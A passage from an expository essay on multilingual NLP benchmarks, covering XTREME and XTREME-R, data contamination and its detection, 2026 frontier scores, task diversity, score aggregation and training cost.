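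Replacing a benchmark with a more difficult version makes scores hard to compare over time. XLM-R scored 68.2 on XTREME and 65.3 on XTREME-R, and mBERT fell from 59.6 to 54.1, although neither model had changed. If one system scored 81 on the old benchmark and another scored 70 on the new one, a reader can't tell which is better. The baselines that Ruder's team ran again give only a rough link between the two scales, because the two models' scores fell by different amounts.

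Some of the retained tasks changed too. Part-of-speech tagging, name recognition and Tatoeba gained languages. For name recognition, systems no longer received sentences already divided into words. For Tatoeba, XTREME-R fine-tuned models on English question answering before the test, which improved their results considerably. Even on MLQA, whose questions stayed the same, XLM-R's average moved from 71.6 to 72.7 between the two studies. A designer who wants a usable history of scores has to keep a fixed core of tasks and report its results separately, but XTREME-R's single average combines all the tasks.

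Ruder's team also built a diagnostic suite, which is another way to keep a test useful for longer. They wrote question templates, such as one that generates "Ben is smaller than Frank. Who is less small?", and had translators adapt them to 50 languages. XLM-R, fine-tuned on English questions, got 23.7% wrong in English and 52.4% wrong on average. It failed 99.9% of the questions in Yoruba and all of them in Wolof. Error rates were also high in some languages with plenty of text, such as Hebrew (87.6%) and Chinese (82.2%). These 2021 figures no longer describe current models, but a breakdown like this can show room for improvement that an average hides.

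### Contamination

Contamination can also raise scores. If a model was trained on the test items, or on translations of them, the benchmark looks easier than it is. Testers usually check for contamination by searching the training data for passages that match the test. When a developer keeps that data secret, they instead check whether the model can reproduce the test's wording. Both methods can miss translated items because they look for specific wording, which translation changes.

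In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) deliberately contaminated two small multilingual models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B. They used LLaMA to translate three English multiple-choice tests into seven languages, then trained separate copies of the models on each translation until the copies had memorised it. Finally, they gave each copy the original English version of its test.

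On MMLU, the academic exam, the original LLaMA scored 63.8, and the copy trained on the English test itself scored 98.0. The copy trained only on the Spanish translation scored 80.6 and the one trained only on the Italian scored 79.9, although the translations were imperfect. Training on the German or Japanese translation added less than three points. The gains were larger on a mathematics test, where LLaMA's score rose from 42.0 to between 81.7 and 95.1, depending on the language. On a science test the results were mixed, and some copies got worse, which Yao and colleagues attribute to poor translation.

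They then ran three published detectors on the contaminated copies. The first, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the test's questions in their official order than in a shuffled one, caught three of the 48 copies. The second has the model fill in a missing answer option, and it barely distinguished clean models from contaminated ones. The third measures how much of the answer text a model reproduces word for word. It exposed the copies trained in English (73% for LLaMA on MMLU, against 10% for the clean model) but gave those trained on translations lower scores than the clean model.

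Yao's team proposed a different kind of check, which replaces the wrong options in each question with correct answers to other questions. A model that understands the question should do better on this version, because many of the new options are unrelated to it. If a model has memorised the answers, it has trouble choosing between the options because it has learned all of them as correct.

These experiments tested transfer from translations to English. Transfer from English is the bigger worry for a multilingual benchmark, because English tests are the most widely copied on the web. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Srivastava and colleagues in which models recalled memorised English text when prompted in other languages, including some with few resources. A model that has learned the English answers to MMLU can therefore probably recall some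 of them when tested in Yoruba.

### Testing for contamination in 2026

Uppadhyay and colleagues' October 2026 audit of multilingual benchmarks includes the widest recent check for test items in models' training data. They tested seven open models on nine datasets with a method called STAMP, in which a large model writes nine paraphrases of each test item. If the model being tested does reliably better on the original wording than on the paraphrases, the original was probably in its training data. The team flagged each model-language pair for which the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05).

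They also ran a quiz on eight datasets, in which the model has to tell the original item from four slightly altered copies. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table also includes results from earlier studies, which used other methods and models.

| Dataset | Content | Earlier studies: models flagged | STAMP: model-language pairs flagged | Quiz: originals recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
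| PAWS-X | Sentence pairs | 9 of 10 | 67.9% | 32.6% |
| MGSM | School mathematics | – | 45.5% | 30.9% |
| AfriMGSM | The same, in African languages | – | 21.0% | 18.4% |
| MMMLU | Academic exam | – | 2.0% | 19.6% |
| Global MMLU | Academic exam | – | 1.7% | 17.5% |
| FLORES | Translation | 7 of 7 | 1.2% | – |
| INCLUDE | Regional exams | – | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| MILU | Indian exams | – | 0.0% | 21.7% |

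STAMP and the quiz both indicate that the models had already been exposed to PAWS-X and MGSM. STAMP's threshold would flag about 5% of clean pairs by chance, so the rates of 1% or 2% near the bottom of the table are not evidence of contamination. On Global MMLU, STAMP flagged five of 292 pairs, all for Gemma 3 12B. A high rate means that a model has some memory of the wording in many languages, but it does not measure how many points that memory adds to the model's score.

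Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that a dataset's age and prominence strongly predict contamination. Their results fit that conclusion, but partly because of the models they tested. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, several months before MILU, INCLUDE and Global MMLU, so it could not have been trained on any of them. Three more of the seven models appeared in December 2024, within weeks of those datasets. The largest of the seven has 32 billion parameters, and none is a leading commercial model. The low contamination rates are therefore weak evidence about systems that finished training in 2026.

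STAMP may also miss the kind of leakage that Yao's team studied. If a model has learned the answer to a question from the English MMLU and is given that question in Hindi, it should do equally well on the Hindi original and on nine Hindi paraphrases, since it never memorised the Hindi wording. The test would then have no difference to detect. Global MMLU's low rate of flags may be partly due to leakage through its English source, which has been public since 2020.

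Methods for detecting contamination can disagree widely, as they do on FLORES. Earlier studies flagged all seven models they tested, while STAMP flagged 1.2% of pairs. Uppadhyay's team suggest that the results differ because the older methods look for overlapping text and STAMP looks for an advantage that comes from memory, though the models also differed. Either way, a single method can't establish whether a multilingual test is clean.

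Both of the audit's methods are weaker in low-resource languages. STAMP needs good paraphrases, and the model that writes them performs worse in these languages. The quiz needs altered copies that differ enough from the original. The copies differed by 48.1% in the English part of Global MMLU but by only 5.8% in the Amharic part of AfriMGSM, where even a model that had memorised the test would struggle to tell the copies from the original. On AfriMGSM as a whole, models recognised 45.7% of the English items and 15.3% of the non-English items. The models may have been trained on less of the test in African languages, or the quiz may not work in those languages.

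Another fault of the quiz is that its prompt names the dataset, which can affect the result. AfriMGSM and MGSM share their English questions, so the team could give the models 100 identical items under both names. The recognition rate differed between the two names by nearly 10 points on average, and by 23 points for Gemma 3 12B.

Developers could check for contamination much better, because they have the training data. The audit examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. Only three included any contamination results, and all three relied on techniques made for English. Designers can protect a test by hiding its answers or restricting access to it, or they can keep writing new questions. New questions again make scores hard to compare across years, because each year's models are tested on different questions.

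### Frontier scores in 2026

By late 2025 the strongest models were scoring around 90% on the most common multilingual tests. In *Bluesky Thread*, Kellogg (2025) reposted Google's results for Gemini 3 and three other models. The four scored between 89.1 and 91.8 on multilingual MMLU. Anthropic reported higher figures in its system card for the Claude 5 models and, three months later, in the one for the 5.1 models.

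| Test | Languages | Model | Date | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual MMLU | 14 | Gemini 3 | November 2025 | 91.8 |
| Global PIQA (common sense) | More than 100 | Gemini 3 | November 2025 | 93.4 |
| INCLUDE | 44 | Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 90.5 |
| Global MMLU | 42 | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 94.0 |
| MILU | 11 | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 93.0 |

Global MMLU is saturated for the leading models. In its September card, Anthropic reported scores of 94.0 for Fable 5.1 and 93.6 for its predecessor, Fable 5. In June, it had reported 93.2 for Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. The 0.4-point difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 is therefore the same size as the difference between two tests of one underlying model. Each score came from a single run. On MILU, where Anthropic averaged five runs, Fable 5.1 scored 0.1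 points higher than Fable 5.

Part of the gap between a score and 100 also can't be closed, because some official answers are wrong or unclear. *LAG-MMLU* (2025), a test in Latvian and in Giriama, a language of Kenya, warns that translating English benchmarks introduces noise and carries over questions about American laws and customs. Anthropic gives no human score or other ceiling for any of the three tests, so readers can't tell from these figures whether Global MMLU scores can still rise by six points or by one. INCLUDE, whose questions come from local exams, had the largest gap in June, at 9.5 points, but Anthropic left it out of the September card.

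Tests that no longer separate the largest models can still rank weaker ones clearly, which helps researchers choosing among small models. In the September results, the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 scored five points below Fable 5.1 on Global MMLU. In *Gemma 4 31B*, Google DeepMind reports multilingual MMLU scores of 88.4 for the model with 31 billion parameters and 67.4 for E2B, a smaller model in the same open-weight family.

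It is much harder to tell which languages still have headroom. Global MMLU includes Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and Anthropic states that Claude's output quality varies by language, yet both Anthropic system cards report only averages. With an average of 94.0 over 42 languages, five could average just 83 if the other 37 scored 95.5. Anthropic's developer page *Multilingual support* lists languages separately, but as percentages of the English score. A language at 90% would score about 85 if English scored 94, and lower if the English score were lower.

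Low-resource languages probably have the most room left for improvement, because models have seen the least text in them. Contamination checks are also least reliable in these languages, many of which appear in only one dataset. Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, about a year and a half after Global MMLU and MILU came out. A high score in Igbo from such a model could reflect good transfer from other languages, an English answer memorized from MMLU, or both, and an average over 42 languages doesn't show which.

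## Task diversity: testing transfer from words to sentences

An average score can hide poor results on some tasks as well as in some languages. Hu and colleagues included diversity as a criterion because they wanted XTREME's tasks to test transfer at several levels, from words to sentences. A task's level is the size of the unit of text the model has to get right.

Unlike difficulty, diversity is a property of a set of tasks, so how much a dataset adds depends on what the designer has already chosen. A tagging dataset adds a lot of diversity to a benchmark made up of sentence tasks, while a fourth question-answering dataset would add little to XTREME.

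### An example at each level

In part-of-speech tagging, the model gives each word one of 17 labels, such as noun or verb. The labels for "The old dog sleeps" are determiner, adjective, noun, verb. In the Spanish "El perro viejo duerme", the adjective comes after the noun, so a model that has learned from English labels can't rely on English word order and has to identify "viejo" as an adjective.

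Name recognition also requires a label for every word, but most words are labelled "not a name". In "Amina Juma works in Mombasa" and the Swahili "Amina Juma anafanya kazi Mombasa", the model should mark the first two words as one person and the last word as a place. The names look the same in both languages, which helps the model, but they would look different in Georgian, which has its own script.

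Question answering works on phrases. Suppose an English passage contains "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of construction", and the question is how long construction took. The model should mark "eight years". In the German version, "Die Brücke wurde 1932 nach acht Jahren Bauzeit eröffnet", it should mark "acht Jahren". If it marks "nach acht Jahren" (after eight years), it has found the answer but started one word too early. Its F1 score is 80, because it marked both correct words and one extra. On exact match, a stricter measure that XTREME also reports, it scores zero.

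Inference and paraphrase tasks require one label for each pair of sentences. For example, the French sentences "Le professeur a remercié l'étudiant" (the teacher thanked the student) and "L'étudiant a remercié le professeur" have the same words, but the second reverses who thanked whom, so they aren't paraphrases. "Quelqu'un a remercié l'étudiant" (someone thanked the student) isn't a paraphrase of the first sentence either, but it does follow from it, so the correct inference label is "follows".

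Retrieval tests whole sentences. The tester searches up to 1,000 Indonesian sentences in Tatoeba for the one whose vector is closest to that of "Where is the nearest pharmacy?" The translation, "Di mana apotek terdekat?", should come first, ahead of "Di mana bank terdekat?", which asks for the nearest bank.

A model can succeed at one of these levels and fail at another. The two French sentences about thanking have the same sequence of word classes, so a perfect tagger could label both without representing who thanked whom. A model can match the pharmacy sentences because "pharmacy" and "apotek" have similar vectors, even if it has learned little Indonesian grammar. A model that classifies sentence pairs may get many right from a few telltale words, such as a negation.

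The word and sentence levels also overlap. Hu and colleagues found that averaging mBERT's word vectors from the middle layers gave a better sentence vector for the BUCC retrieval task than the single vector that stands for the whole input. They suspect that the single vector loses details of individual words. Retrieval scores may therefore depend a good deal on how well individual words match across languages.

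GLUE covers much less of this range because it has only sentence and sentence-pair tasks. SuperGLUE is broader, but in all eight of its tasks the model chooses among given answers and never has to label every word. This matters less in English, because a model that handles inference well has usually been trained on enough English to handle the words too. In a language the model handles poorly, it might judge a sentence pair correctly from the names, numbers and borrowed words it recognises.

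### Evidence that the levels come apart

XTREME's 2020 results show that a better model doesn't improve equally at every level. The table gives the transfer gaps for mBERT and the stronger XLM-R. It also gives the correlation between each model's scores across languages and the number of Wikipedia articles in each language, a rough measure of how much text exists. The gaps for question answering are in exact match. Retrieval has no gap because each test already pairs English with another language. PAWS-X is missing because its published gap doesn't match its per-language scores.

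| Dataset | Level | Gap, mBERT | Gap, XLM-R | Correlation, mBERT | Correlation, XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | Word | 25.5 | 24.3 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| NER | Word | 23.6 | 19.8 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| XQuAD | Phrase | 25.0 | 16.3 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| MLQA | Phrase | 27.5 | 19.1 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| TyDiQA-GoldP | Phrase | 22.2 | 13.3 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| XNLI | Sentence pair | 16.5 | 10.2 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
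| BUCC | Whole sentence | – | – | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Tatoeba | Whole sentence | – | – | 0.68 | 0.49 |

XLM-R cut the gap by about a third on XQuAD and by less than 5% on tagging. Neither the measure nor the choice of languages explains this difference. By F1, the XQuAD gap fell even more, from about 20 points to 11. Tagging covers 33 languages and XQuAD only 11, but the tagging data includes more languages with little text. XLM-R improved most in such languages on XNLI, gaining 21.5 points over mBERT in Swahili and 8.8 in French, so if anything the tagging gap should have shrunk more than the XQuAD gap.

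The correlations suggest that more text in a language helped mBERT with sentences and phrases but much less with tagging and names. Hu and colleagues conclude that models can't make full use of their pretraining when they transfer to syntactic tasks. This evidence is weaker than the gaps because BUCC covers only five languages and MLQA seven, and a correlation over so few points can be high by chance. XLM-R's correlations are lower, which Hu and colleagues attribute to its pretraining text coming from the web rather than Wikipedia.

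To find out why tagging transferred poorly, they checked whether each run of three word classes (a trigram) in the other languages also occurred in the English training data. The Spanish sentence about the old dog contains the trigram noun, adjective, verb, which is unusual in English. mBERT's accuracy outside English averaged 50.6 on trigrams it had seen in English and 12.1 on those it hadn't. In Japanese and Chinese, it got none of the unseen trigrams right. But unseen trigrams were also hard in English, where accuracy fell from 90.3 to 63.0. Even on familiar trigrams, the other languages were 40 points behind English, so unfamiliar word order can't be the whole explanation.

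Names followed a similar pattern. In Swahili, mBERT correctly labelled 96.3% of the names that also appeared in the English training data and 66.6% of the others. In English the figures were 91.9% and 84.6%. Some of the gap arises because names that recur across languages tend to be short, common and in Latin letters. But in Swahili a large difference remained when Hu and colleagues compared these names separately with other short names, other common names and other names in Latin letters. A good score on name recognition can therefore partly reflect names that were already in the English training data.

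The levels also differ in how much a few labelled examples help. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT on 1,000 examples in the target language instead of on English, its tagging score rose from 71.5 to 87.6. On TyDiQA-GoldP, the same change lowered its F1 from 59.7 to 58.7. The 1,000 tagging examples contain far more information, because a tagged sentence has a label for every word and a question has only one answer. Still, the result suggests that a small number of target-language examples can supply what mBERT lacked in tagging but not what it lacked in question answering.

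mBERT and XLM-R are now old, but later models show the same unevenness. In 2021, Ruder and colleagues found that the much larger mT5 was 15.8 points better than XLM-R on TyDiQA-GoldP and 5.6 better on XNLI, yet 3.5 points worse on tagging. In the 2025 comparison of fine-tuned models described earlier, Llama 3.1 8B also beat XLM-R on inference and lost to it heavily on tagging. Both mT5 and Llama were built to write text, which may suit them badly to labelling words, so the results don't separate the level of the task from the design of the model.

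*Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) trained models in many languages and tested each model in all the other languages to see which pairs transfer well. The pattern for tagging closely resembled that for parsing, another grammatical task, while patterns for the other tasks were less alike. The correlation between the patterns for tagging and mBERT-based topic classification was 0.64. A good source language for one task is therefore only a fair guide to the best source for another.

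### Why the tasks leave out writing

Hu and colleagues don't explain why none of XTREME's tasks involves writing. One likely reason is that their baselines were encoders, which don't produce text. Another is that writing is hard to score automatically. Wang and colleagues say some writing tasks fail SuperGLUE's evaluability rule because of faults in ROUGE and BLEU, the usual automatic scores for summaries and translations.

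Both measures count the words and sequences of words that an output shares with a reference text written by a person, so a wrong output can score higher than a correct one. If the reference is "The council postponed the vote", the wrong output "The council approved the vote" shares four of its five words, while the correct output "Councillors put the decision off" shares only "the". In languages such as Finnish and Turkish, where words take many endings, a correct word with a different ending can also count as a miss. Despite these problems, XGLUE, another multilingual benchmark from 2020, included writing tasks.

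Leaving out writing was easier to defend when people used multilingual models mainly to classify and search. Most people now use models to write, and scores on the older tasks are a poor guide to how well the models write. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compared benchmark scores with the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. In five languages, the rank correlation was between 0.71 and 0.85 for the mathematics test MGSM and generally lower for XNLI and XQuAD. People's votes are also an imperfect measure of quality, since people can prefer an answer that is wrong.

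Automatic scoring is still a problem. In the *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), news summarization correlated less with the other tasks than any of them did with one another. The paper suggests that this may be due to ROUGE, which scores summaries by word overlap, rather than to summarization being a separate ability. Using another model to judge the text avoids counting words but brings back the problem of unreliable judges.

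*MUG-Eval* (2025) gives a model tasks that it can complete only by communicating in the language under test, and counts how often it succeeds. In one, a version of twenty questions, the model has to identify a word from the answers to its own questions. Because success is easy to check, the method needs neither a reference text nor a judge, so testers can use it in almost any language. However, it measures only whether the message was understood, so a model that writes clumsy, ungrammatical Yoruba could still win the game.

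### Combining the tasks into one score

Designers of a benchmark with several kinds of task have to decide how to combine the scores. XTREME's overall score is the plain average of its nine task scores, with F1 and exact match averaged first for question answering. Wang and colleagues had already weighted every SuperGLUE task equally because they had no "fair criterion" for weighting them differently.

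When a benchmark weights every dataset equally, levels with more datasets count for more. Three of XTREME's nine datasets are for question answering, so question answering makes up a third of the score. The choice of datasets can also determine which model ranks higher. In the 2020 results, mBERT scored only slightly higher than MMTE, the encoder from a translation system trained on parallel text in 103 languages.

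| Dataset | mBERT | MMTE |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 65.4 | 67.4 |
| PAWS-X | 81.9 | 81.3 |
| POS | 71.5 | 73.5 |
| NER | 62.2 | 58.3 |
| XQuAD | 57.0 | 55.3 |
| MLQA | 52.8 | 50.9 |
| TyDiQA-GoldP | 51.8 | 51.0 |
| BUCC | 56.7 | 59.8 |
| Tatoeba | 38.7 | 37.9 |
| **Average of nine** | **59.8** | **59.5** |
| **Average without NER** | **59.5** | **59.6** |

mBERT owes its lead to name recognition, where it scored 3.9 points higher. On the other eight datasets, MMTE is ahead by 1.25 points in total, so it leads the average by about 0.1 if name recognition is left out. There is a case for leaving it out, because its labels are automatic and it has no human baseline. Its sentences also come from Wikipedia, as did mBERT's pretraining text, which may have given mBERT an advantage. Differences this small are best treated as a tie, but a leaderboard still has to put one model above the other.

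Counting wins instead of averaging scores favours mBERT, which is ahead on six of the nine datasets. But three of those six datasets test question answering. Counting them as one task cuts mBERT's lead to four to three, and also leaving out named entity recognition makes the two models level.

Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, argue that ranking by the mean may have created an "illusion of progress", and propose voting rules instead. Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) use one such rule, the Borda count, in *MMTEB*, a very large benchmark for embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search and similar uses. The models are ranked on each task, and a model earns points for every model ranked below it. In the main multilingual ranking of 12 models, multilingual-mpnet-base came sixth with an average of 52.0, one place above multilingual-e5-small, which averaged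 55.5. A model can rank above another with a higher average if it does slightly better on many tasks and much worse on a few.

Voting has its own problems. Arrow's theorem, a result from the theory of elections, proves that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Zhang and Hardt applied the theorem to benchmarks and found a trade-off between diversity and stability. If models rank differently on different tasks, small changes can reorder the final ranking. A designer who chooses diverse tasks should therefore expect a less stable leaderboard.

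Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings*, measured this instability. They took the MMTEB results for nine kinds of task in five languages, ranked the models in 15 ways, and varied the datasets where there were enough of them. Their rankings had correlations with the official leaderboard of 0.85 to 0.98 for matching translated sentences, but 0.50 to 0.92 for retrieval (finding documents that answer a query). Only one model, llama-embed-nemotron-8b, stayed among the most consistent across tasks in all five languages. That result mostly shows stability under different ranking methods, because many combinations of task and language had too few datasets to vary.

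### Objections to single scores and general claims

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) criticize leaderboards for problems that no method of averaging would fix. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* compares what raises a model's place on a leaderboard with what makes it useful to the people who build systems with it. Any gain in accuracy can be useful, but it counts on a leaderboard only if the model overtakes another. They imagine a task on which a simple model scores 78%, a somewhat better one 81%, and a large BERT model 92%. A small, cheap model that scores 85% might be what many people need, but the leaderboard gives nobody a reason to build it. Rankings also usually ignore cost and whether a model works equally well for different groups.

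Because people have different needs, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want leaderboards to require figures such as model size, speed and energy use, and to let each user choose how to weight them, instead of proposing a better formula. They also suggest reporting results for the group that a model serves worst. In a multilingual benchmark, that would mean reporting the lowest score for any language next to the average.

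Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to claims based on such scores because, in their view, no finite set of datasets can measure general language understanding. They argue that a real test of it would take its tasks from a theory of what understanding involves. GLUE's designers instead asked colleagues for proposals and filtered them mainly on practical grounds, which produced "samples of convenience". Raji and colleagues call the GLUE tasks "hardly diverse" compared with what people do with language. They count two tasks on single sentences, two on similarity and paraphrase, and four on inference (GLUE has nine tasks, not eight, but this doesn't affect the argument). They also note that GLUE mixes knowledge of English with knowledge of the world, and that a one-point gain can mean different things on different datasets.

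XTREME is partly open to the same criticism. Its levels give it a principle of selection that GLUE lacked, but its designers could choose only from existing datasets, and it has no conversation or writing tasks. Hu and colleagues call it only "a glimpse" of a model's ability to generalise across languages. The case for diversity is stronger if it supports the smaller claim that a good average is better evidence than a good score on XNLI alone, even if it falls well short of showing general understanding. A model is less likely to benefit from quirks in all nine datasets than in one.

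### How XTREME-R broke the scores down

Ruder and colleagues cite Ethayarajh and Jurafsky as a reason to move away from a single score. XTREME-R still has an average score, but its designers also planned separate leaderboards for tasks and languages, and asked for each model's size and training data. They added two tools for finding where a model makes errors.

ExplainaBoard groups test items by a property such as answer length and scores each group separately. Ruder and colleagues used it to examine ERNIE-M on XQuAD. In almost all eight languages they studied, the model did best on the shortest answers and worst on the longest, with a difference of more than 40 points in Greek. It also did better on long questions in Chinese but worse on them in Hindi. XLM-R was weaker overall but beat ERNIE-M on longer answers in English and shorter ones in Turkish.

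Such breakdowns can mislead if readers take every difference seriously. XQuAD has 1,190 questions per language, so each of four equal groups has about 300. The score for one group then has a margin of error of about five points. With many properties, languages and systems to compare, some groups will favour the weaker system by chance. A 40-point difference in Greek is far too large to be due to chance.

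The second tool, MultiCheckList, is the set of template questions on which XLM-R failed about half the time. It has six tests, each of a single skill. In one, the model must pick out a person's nationality from a statement of their job and nationality. In another, it must identify who is least happy about a project when one person is happy and a second is extremely happy. The table shows XLM-R's 2021 error rates in four of the languages and the average over all 50.

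| Test | English | Turkish | Marathi | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 7.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 94.4 | 47.3 |
| Intensifiers ("extremely") | 90.4 | 84.4 | 83.0 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Properties (shape, colour, age) | 38.5 | 72.5 | 82.8 | 33.0 | 64.8 |
| Job or nationality | 0.0 | 0.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 26.7 |
| Animal or vehicle | 6.0 | 21.0 | 45.0 | 94.5 | 51.6 |
| Animal or vehicle, second version | 0.5 | 14.1 | 86.4 | 71.2 | 32.8 |

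XLM-R failed the test of intensifiers in nearly every language, including English, so the problem was the task rather than transfer. When telling jobs from nationalities, it made no mistakes in English but got every example wrong in Marathi and Chinese, which is a failure of transfer. A single average over the six tests would mix failures at the task with failures of transfer.

Error rates of exactly 0 or 100 need some caution because all the questions in a test come from a few templates, so one awkward translation can spoil a whole test in a language. Ruder and colleagues found several such problems. One Japanese question came out as something like "Who is more not calm?", and names take different endings in Turkish and Finnish. XLM-R's total failure on Turkish comparisons may reflect the template's wording as well as a gap in what the model learned. Separating the two would take several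 independently written templates for each skill, which is affordable, since the whole suite cost only $4,360 to translate.

### Do more tasks measure more abilities?

Since 2025, several groups have checked whether the tasks in multilingual benchmarks measure different things. They usually test many models and see whether those that do well on one task also do well on another. By this measure, many tasks look redundant. In the Estonian benchmark, scores for inflecting words and for defining them correlated at 0.98, and scores for trivia, exams and grammar were also closely correlated. *MUG-Eval*'s three tasks all correlated above 0.75 with three established benchmarks.

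Enevoldsen and colleagues used this redundancy to shorten MMTEB. They began with 550 tasks and removed machine-translated datasets, those with unclear licences and highly specialised ones, which left 343. They then predicted each model's score on each task from its scores on the other tasks, using a linear regression fitted to the other models. They dropped the most predictable task and repeated the process until every remaining task had a rank correlation below 0.8 between predicted and actual scores. They kept any task whose removal would leave a language without that kind of task. The final benchmark has 132 tasks, so more than half of the 343 were largely redundant.

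But high correlations partly result from comparing very good models with very bad ones. A large recent model will usually beat a small old one on every task, whatever the tasks measure. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which covers models that read documents as images, tried to remove this effect. Across 45 models, the average correlation between tasks was 0.66, but it fell to 0.09 after controlling for each model's general ability, estimated from its average on the remaining tasks.

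The remaining correlations followed the types of task, which suggests that the tasks measure separate abilities. They averaged 0.38 for pairs from the same family and 0.07 for pairs from different families. Scores that were mostly noise would also look unrelated, but they would rarely produce this pattern (p = 0.009). However, there were only seven pairs within families.

Designers also disagree about whether correlated tasks are a fault. *EuraGovExam* (2026), a benchmark of civil service exams in several languages, found groups of tasks on which models' scores rise and fall together. The paper treats these groups as a strength, because each may reflect an underlying ability that developers can work on. It adds that high correlations across all tasks would fit a benchmark that measures one coherent set of skills. That aim is reasonable for an exam, but XTREME's criterion requires tasks that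 differ.

Task names are a poor guide to which tasks test different skills. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many scores by a few hidden skills. It found that clustering texts by topic and classifying them depended on different skills, even though the two tasks look similar. Designers who sort tasks by type, or by level as in XTREME, may therefore keep several tasks that test the same skill and miss tasks that would test another.

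Benchmark designers can't choose tasks by statistics alone either. Filtering out predictable tasks tends to keep badly scored ones, because a faulty measure produces results that can't be predicted from other tasks. The Estonian summarization test, with its doubtful ROUGE scores, would probably pass such a filter more easily than the more reliable inflection test. Enevoldsen and colleagues had people who knew the languages review the remaining tasks, where such people could be found, and replaced some of the tasks by hand.

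## Training cost: what it takes to run the benchmark

XTREME requires fine-tuning on each task to take less than a day on a single GPU. Hu and colleagues set this limit so that researchers with little computing power could use the benchmark. The limit doesn't cover pretraining, which takes far more than one GPU for a multilingual model, but users can download a pretrained model. The rule doesn't specify a GPU or a model, and this omission mattered within a year.

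### Six training runs instead of 122

XTREME keeps its cost down mainly by training only in English. Seven of the nine datasets need a fine-tuned model. XQuAD and MLQA share an English training set, so six runs cover all seven. If a researcher trained a separate model for every task in every language, the number of runs would be

15 + 7 + 33 + 40 + 11 + 7 + 9 = 122

for XNLI, PAWS-X, tagging, names, XQuAD, MLQA and TyDiQA-GoldP. (XQuAD includes all seven MLQA languages, so sharing those runs would bring the total down to 115.) At just under a day each, six runs take less than a week and 122 take four months.

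Hu and colleagues generally trained mBERT for two passes over the training data, in batches of 32 examples. Training updates the model's parameters once per batch, and each update counts as one step. The table gives the approximate number of steps for each run at those settings.

| English training data | Datasets it serves | Examples | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference pairs | XNLI | 392,702 | 24,500 |
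| Questions on paragraphs | XQuAD, MLQA | 87,599 | 5,500 |
| Paraphrase pairs | PAWS-X | 49,401 | 3,100 |
| Tagged sentences | POS | 21,253 | 1,300 |
| Sentences with names | NER | 20,000 | 1,250 |
| Questions on paragraphs | TyDiQA-GoldP | 3,696 | 230 |

XNLI accounts for about two thirds of the training steps. A GPU can take up to 3.5 seconds per step and still finish XNLI in a day. For XLM-R, a larger model, the team used batches of 16, which doubles the XNLI steps to about 49,000 and halves the time available for each.

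Testing added little computing. XNLI's 15 test sets have 75,150 pairs, while the model goes through 785,404 pairs in training. A training pair takes roughly three times as much computing as a test pair, because training also involves working out how to change the model's parameters. By that estimate, testing in all 15 languages was about 3% of the computing, so in 2020 a limit on training alone was enough to keep XNLI practical to run.

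### What training only in English gives up

Hu and colleagues concede that English is not the best source language for every target, but looking for a better one multiplies the number of runs. Trying ten source languages for each of the six training sets would take 60 runs.

For three tasks, they could also train mBERT on labelled data in the target languages. The table compares the F1 scores.

| Training data for mBERT (2020) | Tagging | Names | TyDiQA-GoldP |
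|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 71.5 | 62.2 | 59.7 |
| 1,000 examples in the target language | 87.6 | 77.9 | 58.7 |
| All examples in the target language | 89.8 | 88.3 | 74.5 |
| All languages together | 91.5 | 89.1 | 77.6 |

These are large gains, and the extra computation is a weak reason to forgo them. A run on 1,000 examples takes about 63 steps at the same settings, so 40 runs for name recognition would take about 2,500 steps, twice as many as the single English run. Training on all languages together gave the best scores and needs only one run per task, though a longer one. Labelled data is the scarcer resource, and XTREME had it outside English for only these three tasks.

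Machine translation can supply the missing training data, but computing then becomes a problem. On XNLI, mBERT's score rose from 65.4 to 74.6 when Hu and colleagues trained it on English examples translated into each target language, and to 75.1 when they combined the translations. Training on fifteen versions of the XNLI data takes about 368,000 steps, so a GPU would have to complete more than four steps per second to finish in a day. The leaderboard's best scores came largely from this method, which makes the one-GPU limit hard to meet even though the tasks themselves met it.

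A better argument for English-only training is that it is the most effective way to measure how much multilingual knowledge a model already has from pretraining, as Ruder and colleagues argued in 2021. A model trained on thousands of Swahili labels can score well in Swahili without transferring anything. But they also note that training in English favours English, so part of the transfer gap comes from the choice of source language. Models trained in each target language perform more evenly across languages.

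### The limit under strain in 2021

Ruder's team kept XTREME's principles for XTREME-R, but the models had become too large to train on a single GPU. At two bytes each, mT5's 13 billion parameters take up 26 gigabytes of memory, and ordinary training needs several times that for the adjustments it computes at each step. For most tasks, the team fine-tuned mT5 for 10,000 steps with batches of 131,072 tokens (the pieces into which a model splits text).

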